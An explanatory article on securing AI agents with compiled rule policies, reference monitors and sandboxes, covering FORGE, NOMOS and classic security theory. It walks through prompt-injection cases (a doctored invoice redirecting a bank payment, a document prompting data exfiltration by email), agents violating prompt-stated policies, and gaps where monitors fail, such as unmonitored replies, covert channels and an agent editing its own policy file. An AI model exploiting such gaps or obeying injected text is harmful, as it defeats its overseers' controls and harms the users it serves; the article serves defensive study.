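# Compiled policies and quarantined environments for AI agents: what they guarantee and what they leave uncovered

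## What a compiled policy and a quarantined environment are

A compiled policy is a set of machine-checkable rules, produced from a written policy before an AI agent runs, that always gives the same result for the same action and facts. A quarantined environment is an isolated place to run the agent, such as a process sandbox, a container or a virtual machine, where every exit is supervised. The two make up one security design. The agent works inside the environment, and any action that would reach something outside must first go through a program that checks it against the rules and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for approval. Security engineers worked out most of the underlying ideas in the early 1970s for shared mainframe computers.

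Provos's *IronCurtain* presents a prototype personal assistant with a short policy. The owner writes two sentences in plain English: the agent may perform all local operations in git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, and must ask a human before any other git operation. Compilation turns these sentences into three rules. The first allows five read-only commands, the second allows five that change the local copy, and the third holds the four that contact a remote server, such as `git_push`, until the owner approves. For an agent that needs a full command line, IronCurtain supplies a container with no network connection and only two channels to the outside. One leads to the program that holds the rules, and the other carries traffic between the agent and its language model.

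### From a proposed call to an effect

An agent of this kind is a language model connected to tools, which are functions for jobs such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a payment. The model only produces text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer lists the available operations and the format of their inputs, and the model outputs a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. The developer's application then runs the operation and returns the result, and the model continues until it produces a final answer. Ordinary code always runs between the request and its effect, so a developer can add a check there.

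Suppose a bank runs an assistant with a tool `send_money(recipient, amount)`, and the bank's written policy allows payments only to people the customer has named or has paid before. A customer asks the assistant to pay the latest invoice from a plumber she has used for years. An attacker has added a line to the invoice file with an instruction to pay a different account. Trying to redirect an agent with instructions hidden in content it reads is called prompt injection. The model emits `send_money(recipient="7731", amount=420)`, and 7731 is the attacker's account.

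If the policy exists only in the prompt, nothing blocks that call. The model received the bank's clause, the customer's message and the doctored invoice as one sequence of text, any part of which could influence its output, and the application now runs that output. So the clause is only a request, which the model may or may not follow.

Models often fail to comply with a policy in their prompt even when nobody is attacking them. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, gave an agent an airline's written policy in its prompt and checked every call that changed a booking or other record in a customer-service benchmark. Of 353 such calls, 234 (66.3%) broke the policy, though a looser reading of the clause on customer confirmation lowers the figure to 36.8%. The model had 26 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own machines. A larger open model, Llama-3.3-70B, did worse, at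 86.9%. Neither is a frontier model, so the figures are poor evidence about the strongest systems, but they show how little a prompt enforces by itself.

Suppose a small program sits between the request and the payment system. It looks for the recipient, account 7731, among the payees the customer has named and in her payment history, finds it in neither, and refuses the payment. The text in the invoice can change which call the model proposes, but not how the program handles that call. This holds only if the program never relies on the model's claims, so Yu and colleagues build their facts (the recorded state that rules may consult) only from real tool results and what the user typed. If the model claims that the customer has approved account 7731, the program ignores the claim.

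The program applies its rule without judgement, so it would also have refused a genuine payment to a new plumber whose account number appeared only on the invoice.

### The reference monitor and its history

The program in the bank example is a reference monitor, a component outside the model that intercepts each proposed action and allows, denies or escalates it. The term goes back to Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted to run secret and unclassified work on the same machines, for people with different clearances, some of whom would write their own programs and any of whom might be hostile. Anderson saw no practical way to verify an operating system of more than 100,000 instructions, nearly all of which ran with full privileges. He proposed passing every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other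 programs through one mechanism that checks it against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to test exhaustively if necessary. He credited the concept to earlier work by Lampson, Graham and Denning.

The requirement that the monitor always be invoked is now called complete mediation. It means that every security-relevant action passes through the reference monitor before it takes effect. This is hard to achieve, as the tool loop shows. Anthropic can run a few tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the work has usually finished before the developer's application sees any of it. A monitor inside that application cannot stop such a call, so the developer would have to leave those tools switched off or accept that some actions bypass the monitor.

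In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to run someone else's program on one's own data without leaking the data to the program's owner. Total isolation, in which the program may call nothing else, is sufficient, but Lampson called it quite impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information out. He therefore allowed calls to a trusted supervisor and sorted the remaining leaks into three kinds: storage that another program can read later, legitimate outputs such as the bill for the service, and covert channels, which are effects such as the load on the machine that nobody designed to carry information. He doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system. The same doubt applies to any quarantined environment whose agent has to do useful work, because the agent needs some way to send its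 results out.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from the experience of the period, which they offered more as warnings than as absolute rules. The principles include complete mediation and least privilege. Least privilege means that each program and user should have only the permissions the job requires, so that an accident or error does limited damage. For example, a bank assistant that only answers questions about balances should have no payment tool, regardless of its policy on payments.

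Every compiled policy needs a default decision for actions that its rules don't decide. An action on which at least one rule gives a verdict is an enumerated case. For any other action, the monitor applies the default, which may be to allow, to deny or to escalate. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults favors denial. They argued that a mistake in a scheme that grants explicit permission tends to block something legitimate, which people soon notice, while a mistake in a scheme that lists only what is forbidden tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed as long as everybody behaves. Denial has a drawback for agents in particular, because nobody can list in advance everything a general assistant will legitimately need to do.

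Escalation means holding an action until a human, or another judge, approves it. It too has a forerunner in the 1975 paper, whose glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule to follow before access that creates an opportunity for human judgement. Escalation depends on the person who answers, and people misread permission prompts and stop reading them when they see too many.

The trusted computing base is the set of all parts that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. The US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure computers, first published in August 1983 according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*, used the term alongside the reference monitor to explain their grades. For agents, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and three American universities, among others, includes the host operating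 system, the isolation mechanism, the reference monitor and the policy in the trusted computing base. It excludes the model and most tools. Because the policy is included, a wrong rule breaks the guarantee just as a flaw in the operating system does.

### Why rules and isolation need each other

Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as an impenetrable wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The quarantined environment is the wall, and the reference monitor with its compiled policy is the guard.

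An agent can get around a compiled policy if its environment isn't also quarantined. The monitor applies the policy's rules to a description of an action, which may leave out most of what the action does. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has both layers. Anthropic notes that a rule denying a shell command matches the command as written. If the command runs a build script, the monitor checks only the script's name, but the script may open network connections or rewrite files. The sandbox restricts the running process instead. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the operating system applies the boundary to the command and to every process it starts, so the limit holds even when an allowed command does more than its name suggests. Isolation also protects the monitor itself. If an agent can edit the policy file or stop the process that reads it, the policy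 no longer constrains the agent, and the monitor fails Anderson's requirement that it be tamper-proof.

A quarantined environment without a compiled policy fails differently, because it can't separate legitimate and harmful uses of the same tool. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user wants a summary of a vendor's document sent by email. The document contains an injected instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The requested email and the leak both go through the same tool, `send_email(to, body)`. A sandbox can forbid outside email, which blocks both, or permit it, which allows both. Telling them apart requires provenance, the record of which inputs and events may have influenced an action. The paper's rule for this case denies an email to an outside address if it depends on both untrusted input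 and sensitive data, but allows an email that depends only on a public document.

The operating system cannot make those distinctions because it works at the level of files, processes and connections. Browsers have long relied on a similar division of labour, in which the kernel limits which files the browser may write and the browser controls which cookies go to which site.

### The model as an untrusted component

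All of this treats the model the way an operating system treats a program installed by a stranger. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* generalizes this practice, arguing that the model is an untrusted component and that security has to come from the system around it. This position makes no assumption about whether a given model is malicious or easy to fool. The system should stop a forbidden action whether it stems from an attacker, an error or a misaligned objective.

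The main argument for this position is that past defences have failed. Researchers spent years trying to make image classifiers robust to adversarial inputs, but attackers repeatedly got past the defences, and the same has happened with language models. The paper's strongest generalisation from these failures is a conjecture that persistent attackers will always defeat model-based separation of instructions from data. The paper adds that authorisation by interpretation is unreliable because natural language is ambiguous. Making the model deterministic would not be enough, because it can still produce a forbidden action when an attacker alters the input. A second model acting as the guard has the same weaknesses. It also fails Anderson's size condition, because nobody can test a large language model exhaustively.

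The paper acknowledges that training and model-level filters can cut successful attacks substantially, and that controls outside the model require engineering effort and somewhat reduce usefulness. It objects to relying on the model alone. Five of the seven people who wrote *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* also worked on the position paper, so the two should not count as independent support for each other.

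A harder objection is that a capable enough agent will find a flaw in whatever confines it, and recent incidents give this some support. The paper replies that those escapes exploited incomplete implementations, such as exits that nobody had fully mediated, and so do not show that containment is impossible. This is fair, but almost any escape will look like a failure of mediation or least privilege after the fact. The paper also acknowledges that building and validating a complete boundary is difficult, especially around large shared services. Its more persuasive point is that explicit policies can be improved more reliably than models. If the enforcement is correct and stays unchanged, narrowing the set of permitted actions never allows something that was already forbidden, whereas retraining a model might.

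Enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what people intended, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states this limit outright. A company may write "do not share sensitive data", but a formal rule needs a definition of "sensitive", and what counts as sensitive depends on context. Saltzer and Schroeder had already warned that people who must translate their protection needs into a radically different language will make errors. An agent's task is also less settled than the tasks of older systems. A phone app does a known set of jobs, so its makers can fix its permissions in advance, whereas an agent learns its task from the user's message and may learn more about it as it works.

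In the bank example, suppose the doctored invoice names the customer's landlord, whom she pays every month, instead of account 7731. The landlord is in her payment history, so the rule allows the transfer. The money goes to the wrong person even though every component worked as specified.

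## What the guarantee says and which assumptions it rests on

A compiled policy guarantees only that if the rules derive a denial for a proposed action, that action never runs, whatever the model reads or outputs. Palumbo and colleagues state it in this form for FORGE, their reference monitor, first circulated as PCAS. The guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every action the policy concerns and the facts supplied to the rules are true. It does not cover the effects of actions the rules allow.

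### From facts to a verdict

FORGE's policies are written in Datalog, a rule language that began as a way to query databases. Each rule has a conclusion and a list of conditions, and the conclusion holds whenever all the conditions hold. For example, `Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a)` denies an action `a` if it calls a protected service and nobody has approved it.

When the agent proposes an action, FORGE suspends it and assembles a finite set of facts, D. These facts describe the action and its arguments, the verified identity of the user or program behind the agent, and the earlier events that may have influenced the action. An engine then applies the policy P to D until no new conclusions follow. If E is the resulting set of conclusions, the verdict depends on E as follows:

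1. If E contains `Deny(a)`, FORGE blocks the action, even if E also contains `Allow(a)`.
2. If E contains `Allow(a)` and no denial, FORGE runs the action.
3. If E contains neither, FORGE applies the default decision.

After a denial the agent receives an explanation and may try something else.

Datalog is deliberately weaker than a general programming language. On a finite set of facts, evaluation always terminates and yields exactly one result, in time that grows polynomially with the number of facts. A policy written in an ordinary programming language might run forever on some input, and the payment or email it was checking would never get a verdict. FORGE also restricts the use of "not" so that no conclusion can depend on its own absence.

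Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so the effect of a missing fact depends on how a rule uses it. If the record of an approval is missing, the rule above blocks the action, which is inconvenient but safe. Another rule might deny emails influenced by untrusted documents. If the record that a document is untrusted is missing, that rule won't block an email influenced by the document, and the email may go out.

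FORGE also lets a rule call outside functions, including statistical classifiers. The rules still give the same verdict for the same facts, but every classifier mistake becomes a false fact, so such a policy is only as reliable as its classifier.

### The event graph

To enforce rules about influence, FORGE keeps a graph of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. An edge leads from one event to a later event that may depend on it. Palumbo and colleagues illustrate this with their example of the doctored vendor document. The run has seven events:

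| Event | What happens | Untrusted influence | Sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | A system message configures the agent | no | no |
| v1 | The user asks for a summary of the vendor's document | no | no |
| v2 | The agent requests the document | no | no |
| v3 | The file system returns it, with the injected instruction | yes, recorded | no |
| v4 | The agent requests an internal file | yes, derived | no |
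| v5 | The file system returns the file's sensitive contents | yes, derived | yes, recorded |
| v6 | The agent proposes an email to an outside address | yes, derived | yes, derived |

FORGE starts with two labels, one on v3 because the document came from outside and one on v5 because the file is sensitive. The rule `Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d)` spreads the first label by marking an event as tainted if it depends on a tainted event. The rule is recursive, so the label can spread along any number of edges. A matching rule spreads the label for sensitive data. Both labels reach v6, which is also an email to an outside address, so the policy derives `Deny(v6)` and the email is not sent.

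Nobody can tell from outside which messages influenced a model's output, so FORGE assumes that each output depends on every message in the history the model received. This is cautious but imprecise. After v5, every outside email in that conversation carries both labels, even one that only confirms a meeting time. A missing edge is more dangerous than an extra one, because the rules are then applied to an incomplete history.

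FORGE orders two events only if a chain of influence could connect them, for instance because an agent received a message before it produced its next output. A plain log would not be enough when several agents work at once, since one event may precede another in the log without having influenced it. Before each verdict, the monitor waits until the rule engine has received every event that could have influenced the action. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that the engine may still reach a verdict on an incomplete graph of events if a function that FORGE tracks starts parallel tasks that FORGE does not track.

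### What the default decides

The email policy has no rule that allows anything, so it only makes sense if actions are permitted by default. If they were denied by default, it would block every action, including the harmless summary. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a policy of the opposite type, modelled on military classification, which needs actions to be denied by default. It allows an agent to read a file only if the agent's clearance is at least as high as the file's level, and to email only recipients whose clearance is at least as high as the agent's.

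Suppose the bank from the earlier example compiles three rules for its assistant:

1. Allow the assistant to read the customer's own transactions.
2. Allow a payment to anyone in the customer's payment history.
3. Deny a payment above 1,000 unless the customer has confirmed the amount.

| Proposed action | Rules that decide it | Default: allow | Default: deny | Default: escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
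| Read the customer's transactions | 1 allows | runs | runs | runs |
| Pay the landlord 420 because a doctored invoice names the landlord | 2 allows | runs | runs | runs |
| Pay the landlord 5,000 without confirmation | 2 allows, 3 denies | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Pay 420 to the attacker's account, 7731 | none | runs | blocked | held |
| Freeze a stolen card at the customer's request | none | runs | blocked | held |
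| Give the customer an attacker's phone number in the final reply | none, because the reply bypasses the monitor | runs | runs | runs |

It is partly accurate to describe such a policy as a firm guarantee on the listed cases with no coverage elsewhere. No rule separates the theft (a payment to account 7731) from the emergency (a request to freeze a stolen card), so each default treats them alike.

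But denying by default still stops the theft. It blocks every action that no rule allows, including actions nobody thought of, and this is also a guarantee. The bank's written clause, which allowed payments *only* to known payees, depends on this default, because rule 2 lists who may receive money and the default blocks payments to anyone else. The drawback is that the customer with the stolen card can't freeze it through the assistant. If the default is escalation instead, a person decides on both requests.

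The payment to the landlord and the final reply do harm under all three defaults. Rule 2 has already allowed the payment, so no default applies to it, and the reply doesn't pass through the monitor. FORGE also left replies unmonitored in a test against prompt injection. After Palumbo and colleagues excluded attempts that the monitor had blocked, the remaining successful attacks all concerned the agent's final text, which the researchers had not routed through the monitor.

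### Fixed verdicts and miss rates

Many systems rely instead on a filter, such as a classifier or a second model that estimates whether a text or an action is malicious. Suppose a filter lets through 1% of attacks, independently each time. The probability that it stops all of n attempts is 0.99 to the power n. For 300 attempts that is about 0.049, so the probability of at least one miss is about 95%, and the attacker can expect three successes. Reducing the miss rate to 0.1% lowers the probability of at least one miss in 300 attempts to about 26%, but the attacker can raise it to 95% again by making 3,000 attempts, which may be easy if software generates them.

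A rule has no comparable miss rate, because it gives the same verdict on the three-hundredth attempt as on the first if the action and the facts are the same. But a wrong rule is also wrong every time, so an attacker who discovers that payments to the landlord always go through can exploit this without any luck.

The calculation also simplifies by assuming that attempts are independent. A filter that catches one malicious sentence will probably catch close copies of it, so 300 similar attempts are less dangerous than the calculation suggests. But an attacker who adjusts each attempt after the last one failed may do better than it suggests. The calculation is therefore a poor forecast for any particular filter, but it shows why a low miss rate is not a guarantee.

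### The assumptions

**Complete mediation** in FORGE means that every route by which a relevant action can reach the outside world must pass through a function that FORGE has wrapped with a check. FORGE wraps the functions that several agent frameworks use to run tools. It also wraps two common Python libraries for web requests, so the monitor still checks a tool that contacts a web service directly. Palumbo and colleagues claim no guarantee for other routes, such as raw network connections.

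**Accurate facts.** FORGE's rule engine checks credentials itself, so the agent's program cannot falsely claim to act for an administrator. It is harder to ensure that other facts are true. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) examines this problem for a related design, in which the agent must attach to each tool call a machine-checkable proof that the call will keep certain agreed constraints. A program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. The constraints apply to the Airlock's records, so the design also depends on those records continuing to match the world.

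A budget shows how much this takes. For each payment instruction j, let r be the amount in the Airlock's ledger, u the spending limit that the payment provider has issued, and a the amount actually charged. The Airlock writes the ledger entry before it asks the provider to issue the instruction, so u ≤ r. If the provider never charges more than its limit, a ≤ u. Adding up over all instructions gives

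total charged ≤ total in the ledger ≤ budget.

If the ledger recorded spending only when receipts arrived, the agent could overspend before they arrived. The inequality a ≤ u depends on an outside provider keeping its promise not to charge more than the limit. If the provider allows charges slightly above the limit, the ledger has to include that margin. Ciliberto and colleagues also point out that an authentic record may be false. For example, a booking service can send a genuine confirmation for a room that the hotel later cancels.

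The guarantee assumes that the **trusted computing base** is intact. Palumbo and colleagues include in this base the code that intercepts actions, the code that tracks influence, and the monitor. Their guarantee doesn't cover policies that permit actions capable of compromising these parts, such as edits to the policy itself. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) similarly warned in *Edit Automata* that a monitor for ordinary programs may fail if it can't observe a relevant action, if the policy depends on a fact hidden from it, or if the program corrupts the monitor's code or data.

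**A policy that matches intent.** If a policy omits a necessary condition, enforcing the policy won't add it. Palumbo and colleagues check translated rules against the written policy before use, but they offer no formal guarantee for the translation. Ciliberto and colleagues require the world to be safe whenever a record describes it truthfully and satisfies the constraints. For the budget, this follows from the inequalities above. But no proof can establish that the definition of "safe" it relies on is what people wanted. The landlord payment fails this assumption because rule 2 uses past payments as a substitute for the customer's wishes.

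**Isolation.** The agent must be able to act on the system only through calls that the monitor has released. Ciliberto and colleagues state this as three conditions:

- Nothing else the agent does, through files, network connections, shared memory or any other channel, changes the world, the records or the internal state of a running tool.
- A running tool receives nothing from the agent except the input of the call, which stays fixed once the call starts.
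- What happens during the call depends only on the world, the records, the tool's internal state and that input. It does not depend on what the agent is computing in the meantime.

From conditions like these, they prove that an agent's presence adds no new outcomes to a tool call. The proof removes the agent's own steps from any sequence of events during the call. Those steps changed nothing protected, and everything else could have happened without them, so the shortened sequence ends with the same world, records and tool state. Developers can therefore establish what a tool may do when no agent is running, and the result applies to every isolated agent, including a hostile one.

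Without isolation, the argument fails. Suppose an agent makes an unsafe payment by an unsupervised route while a tool is running. If the records stay the same, they no longer describe the world. If they change but still satisfy the constraints, the constraints are too weak to ensure safety. If they change and show a violation, there are two possibilities. Either the description of the tool's possible effects left this outcome out, so the proof was about the wrong system, or it included the outcome, so no valid proof could exist and the Airlock would have refused the call. Listing everything an unconfined agent might do during a call doesn't help if the list always includes a violation, because the Airlock could then never approve anything.

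According to Ciliberto and colleagues, isolation is usually achieved with a container or a lightweight virtual machine. It has no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials, and no network route except to the model's provider, if the agreement permits one. This is what "quarantined environment" means here. The phrase "any other channel" is demanding, though, because when the thing to protect is a secret, it includes the covert channels that Lampson doubted anyone could list completely. Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised their framework in Lean, a system for machine-checked mathematics, but a formal proof can only assume isolation, so engineers and testers have to check whether a particular container provides it.

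### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Some policies are beyond any monitor, even if every assumption holds. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that observe a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would violate the policy. He treated each run of the program as a sequence of steps and a policy as a condition on the whole set of possible runs. A monitor has access only to the run in progress, and only up to the present. An enforceable policy must therefore meet three requirements, where P(σ) means that the run σ is acceptable:

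- The policy judges each run separately, so a set of runs satisfies it exactly when P(σ) holds for every run σ in the set.
- No continuation can repair a violation. If P(τ) is false for a finite run τ, then it is false for every run that begins with τ.
- Every violation shows up after finitely many steps. If P(σ) is false, then it is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some number i.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, meaning that it rules out some definite bad event. "The assistant never pays an unknown account" is a safety property, and so is access control in general. Schneider proved that monitors of this type can enforce only safety properties. He did not claim that they can enforce every safety property, and there are some that no monitor can enforce.

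"Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because an answer may still come however long a customer has waited. A fixed deadline would make it one, because the violation would then happen at a definite moment. But a monitor that can only block actions can't make the agent answer in time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) refines Schneider's theory to deal with such cases by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can observe but not prevent the passing of a deadline or a web search that the model's provider runs on its own servers.

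A more serious limit for agents concerns secrecy. Whether a secret influenced an email depends on what the agent would have written had the secret been different, and a monitor can't observe that alternative run. Schneider concluded that a monitor can't enforce exactly the absence of information flow. Monitors that aim to prevent leaks instead enforce a stricter policy, as FORGE's email rule seems to do, since it also blocks harmless messages. A stricter policy is always available because ruling out more runs never violates a safety property, but a monitor that rules out every run prevents the agent from doing anything useful.

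Schneider's monitors can only stop the program. Ligatti and colleagues asked what becomes possible when a monitor can also alter the sequence of actions, and distinguished four kinds:

- A truncation automaton can only halt the program.
- A suppression automaton can also drop a single action and let the program continue.
- An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions of its own.
- An edit automaton can do all of these.

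FORGE's denials resemble suppression because FORGE drops the forbidden call and lets the agent continue. According to *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018), a monitor that can only halt the agent (truncation) enforces only safety properties, while one that can also add actions (insertion) enforces some requirements that something good must eventually happen. For example, if an agent must release a database within ten steps of locking it, a monitor capable of insertion could release the database itself.

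Ligatti and colleagues require a good monitor to be sound and transparent. It is sound if everything it lets out obeys the policy, and transparent if a run that already obeyed the policy keeps its meaning. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because in their framework a monitor that lets nothing out is sound for any policy, but achieving both is difficult. An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions and release them once the whole series is known to be acceptable, but this is awkward for an agent that needs the result of one call before it can choose the next. For interactive programs, they usually prefer a stricter standard, under which each action of an acceptable run goes through before the monitor processes the next one.

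### Rules that need the history of actions

A monitor's decisions can depend on earlier actions. One of Schneider's examples is a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". The first read moves it to the second state, where it rejects every attempt to send. This rule is crude because it would stop an agent from emailing any summary of a document, which the agent has to read first. FORGE's event graph allows a finer rule that depends on which files the agent read.

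In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue that history is essential for governing agents. They define a policy as a deterministic function of the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the step it proposes next, and a state shared by all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. A rule that only allows or denies returns either 0 or 1.

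Ordinary access control is a special case in which the decision depends only on the agent's identity and the type of action, not on the path or the shared state. It therefore cannot enforce a rule that forbids outside emails only after the agent has read confidential data during the task. It also cannot enforce a rule that requires human approval before any external action, because the approval is an earlier step on the path.

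A single agent's history is sometimes not enough to reveal a violation. Suppose a financial firm must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. An advisory agent reads deal data and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so the violation appears only in a record that covers both. Kaptein and colleagues include the shared state for cases like this.

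Kaptein and colleagues argue that checking such rules need not be slow, because most depend on a few values that the monitor can update after each step, such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read and whether a human has approved. This is a plausible design argument, but their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. They also concede that an agent able to write and run code might act outside the layer that intercepts its calls. They treat complete interception as an unproven assumption about the architecture.

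## How a written policy is compiled into rules, and the errors found in them

The guarantee described so far depends on rules that already exist, but most companies have a document written in ordinary English for human staff. An engineer can translate it into rules by hand, but must then revise them whenever the document changes. Several research groups instead have a language model translate the document before the agent runs, and use ordinary code to enforce the rules. The model can still make errors, but they now occur during translation rather than enforcement.

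Yu and colleagues counted such errors in NOMOS, their policy compiler. They mainly used the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, and translated them into rules with an open 26-billion-parameter model.

### One sentence through the compiler

The airline policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." NOMOS processes it in four passes:

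1. **Parse.** Ordinary code splits the document into clauses and notes the section each clause comes from.
2. **Extract.** The language model proposes candidate rules for the clause. Here it proposes blocking the tool `update_reservation_flights` when the cabin is basic economy. The model's output varies from run to run even at the least random setting, so NOMOS runs this pass five times.
3. **Resolve.** Ordinary code checks whether each candidate could work at all. For this one, it confirms that the condition is on an approved list, that the tool exists, and that the tool takes the reservation number the condition needs. It repairs or rejects candidates that fail. A majority vote across the five runs then drops any combination of rule type, condition and tool that most runs did not produce.
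4. **Materialize.** Ordinary code writes out the surviving rules and a report of every repair and rejection.

The result is a record with five fields:

| Field | Value for this sentence |
|---|---|
| id | `AIR-AUTO-FBD-03` |
| type | FORBIDDEN |
| tools | `update_reservation_flights` |
| predicate | `cabin_is_basic_economy` |
| clause | "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." |

A predicate is a named condition that a small program evaluates as true or false from recorded facts. NOMOS keeps each rule's source clause so that an auditor can compare the two. The monitor also returns the clause to the agent with each refusal, but the clause does not affect the verdict. A binding attaches one rule to one tool, so a rule that guards six tools has six bindings.

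The language model must choose predicates from a fixed list of 34 across three customer-service domains. A person prepares this list in advance, along with the program that evaluates each predicate, and records which arguments each predicate reads and which tools can clear it. For example, a tool that looks up a customer's identity clears the predicate "the user has not been authenticated". Because every part of a rule is a name from a known list, the compiler can check rules by comparing sets of names, which takes milliseconds and needs no theorem prover or second model.

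The vocabulary also prevents reversed rules. In an earlier version of NOMOS, the model wrote rules freely, and in one domain some of them blocked exactly what the policy permitted. Now the model can only complete the phrase "block when", and code derives the rule's type from the condition the model picks. This matters for clauses that grant permission. For example, the airline policy lists the grounds on which a customer may cancel a flight, such as a booking less than 24 hours old, and the compiled rule blocks a cancellation when none applies.

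### What happens when a fact is missing

NOMOS has two types of rule. A FORBIDDEN rule blocks a call while its predicate is true, and a PRECONDITION rule blocks a call until its predicate is true. An engineer could write most rules either way if the monitor had every relevant fact, but the two types behave differently when a fact is missing, as FORGE's rules do.

The rule against changing basic-economy flights lets a change through without warning if no tool result has recorded the cabin. The precondition for bookings, by contrast, blocks a booking until there is a record that the customer agreed to it. The compiler therefore defaults to preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

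A spelling difference can have the same effect as a missing fact. Yu and colleagues also compiled policies for AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. One prohibition used the predicate `recipient_unknown`, which reads an argument named `recipient`, but the compiler bound it to an email tool whose argument is named `recipients`. The predicate therefore returned false, and the prohibition never blocked an email. In the rules for AgentDojo's office-work tasks, five of six bindings were inactive for similar reasons.

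Yu and colleagues added a check that compares the arguments a predicate reads with those the tool accepts. If they don't match, the check substitutes, where possible, a broader predicate that tests whether the user named the target of the action. This changes the rule's meaning slightly. The broader predicate makes no exception for people the user has paid before, so the repaired rule errs by refusing too much.

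### The defects that static checks found

The checks in the third pass are short enough to state in full. Let T be the set of tools that a candidate rule guards, S the set of all tools in the domain, and W the set of tools that change records. For a predicate π, let Enable(π) be the tools that can clear it and Reads(π) the arguments it reads. NOMOS then does the following:

- It rejects the rule if Enable(π) is not empty but contains no tool in S.
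- It replaces T with T ∩ S, which removes tools that do not exist. A rule written for "all tools" survives this step only if its predicate applies to the whole conversation.
- If π concerns user confirmation, it replaces T with T ∩ W.
- It removes from T every tool that accepts none of the arguments in Reads(π), unless π reads no arguments.
- It removes Enable(π) from T.
- It rejects the rule if T is now empty.

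A separate check looks for rules that make contradictory demands on the same tool.

The retail policy shows why removing Enable(π) is necessary. It requires the agent to establish the customer's identity at the start of the conversation, by email address or by name and postcode. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked all tools until the customer was authenticated, including `find_user_id_by_email` and a similar tool that searches by name and postcode. The agent has no other way to authenticate a customer, so under this rule it could never have authenticated anyone or used any tool. NOMOS removed the two lookup tools from T, and the final rule guards ten others.

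Yu and colleagues report these counts for all the structural defects, meaning rules that name real tools but can't work properly:

| Defect | Effect if enforced | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule guards the tools that would clear it | Deadlock | 0 | 4 |
| The rule requires confirmation for read-only tools | The agent needs approval to look up a flight | 5 | 0 |
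| The predicate reads an argument the tool lacks | The rule never evaluates properly | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain can clear the predicate | Permanent block | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers "all tools" and code can't narrow it | Restrictions on unrelated tools | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

The missing-argument defect in retail came from a sentence that is barely a policy and tells the agent to collect all the items to be changed into a list before making the call. The model bound this to four tools, two of which change an order's address or payment method and take no list of items. In the airline domain, the permanent blocks included rules that required authentication, although the domain has no authentication tool. The checks rejected no candidate for naming a nonexistent tool, so checking only for invented names would have missed every defect in the table.

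After these checks, the majority vote dropped three airline candidates and one retail candidate. NOMOS then merged 42 airline duplicates and 45 retail duplicates, which left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. Merging accounts for most of the fall from 79 airline candidates to 10 rules, because five runs over the same document mostly produce the same rules. The runs can also repeat the same mistake. For example, five airline candidates tied a clause about insurance to the same unsuitable tool. The percentages are shares of candidates, so they count a repeated error more than once.

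A second experiment measured how many faulty rules would reach the monitor without the checks. Yu and colleagues drew a new pool of 69 airline and 46 retail candidates and compiled it repeatedly with different checks switched off. With no checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function, more than half in each domain. With every check on, the compiler produced 8 airline and 4 retail rules, all of which could function. The result without checks is more informative, because the test for whether a rule can function detects the same faults that the checks remove.

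Errors appeared even when Yu and colleagues compiled the airline policy with a frontier model. Six of its 91 candidate rules referred to arguments that their tools lacked. The model also produced an authentication rule covering all 14 airline tools, which would have refused every call the agent made. NOMOS caught that rule only when loading the finished file, because the monitor repeats most of the checks at that point. A single compilation of one policy is weak evidence of how often current models make such errors. The main counts are also limited to one small model and two policies. Yu and colleagues have published every enforced rule, but they have not released the compiler for others to test.

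### Replaying rules over recorded conversations

Static checks can't detect a rule that works as written but forbids the wrong thing. The telecom policy in τ²-bench tells the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". During development, NOMOS turned this into a rule that passed every static check but banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

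To find such rules, Yu and colleagues recorded an agent working without a monitor. They ran the compiled rules over the recorded calls and counted the calls the monitor would have refused in conversations the benchmark scored as successful. A rule that often refuses calls in successful conversations is probably wrong. The method needs no new tests and no language model, because the transcripts already exist and the monitor always returns the same result for the same history.

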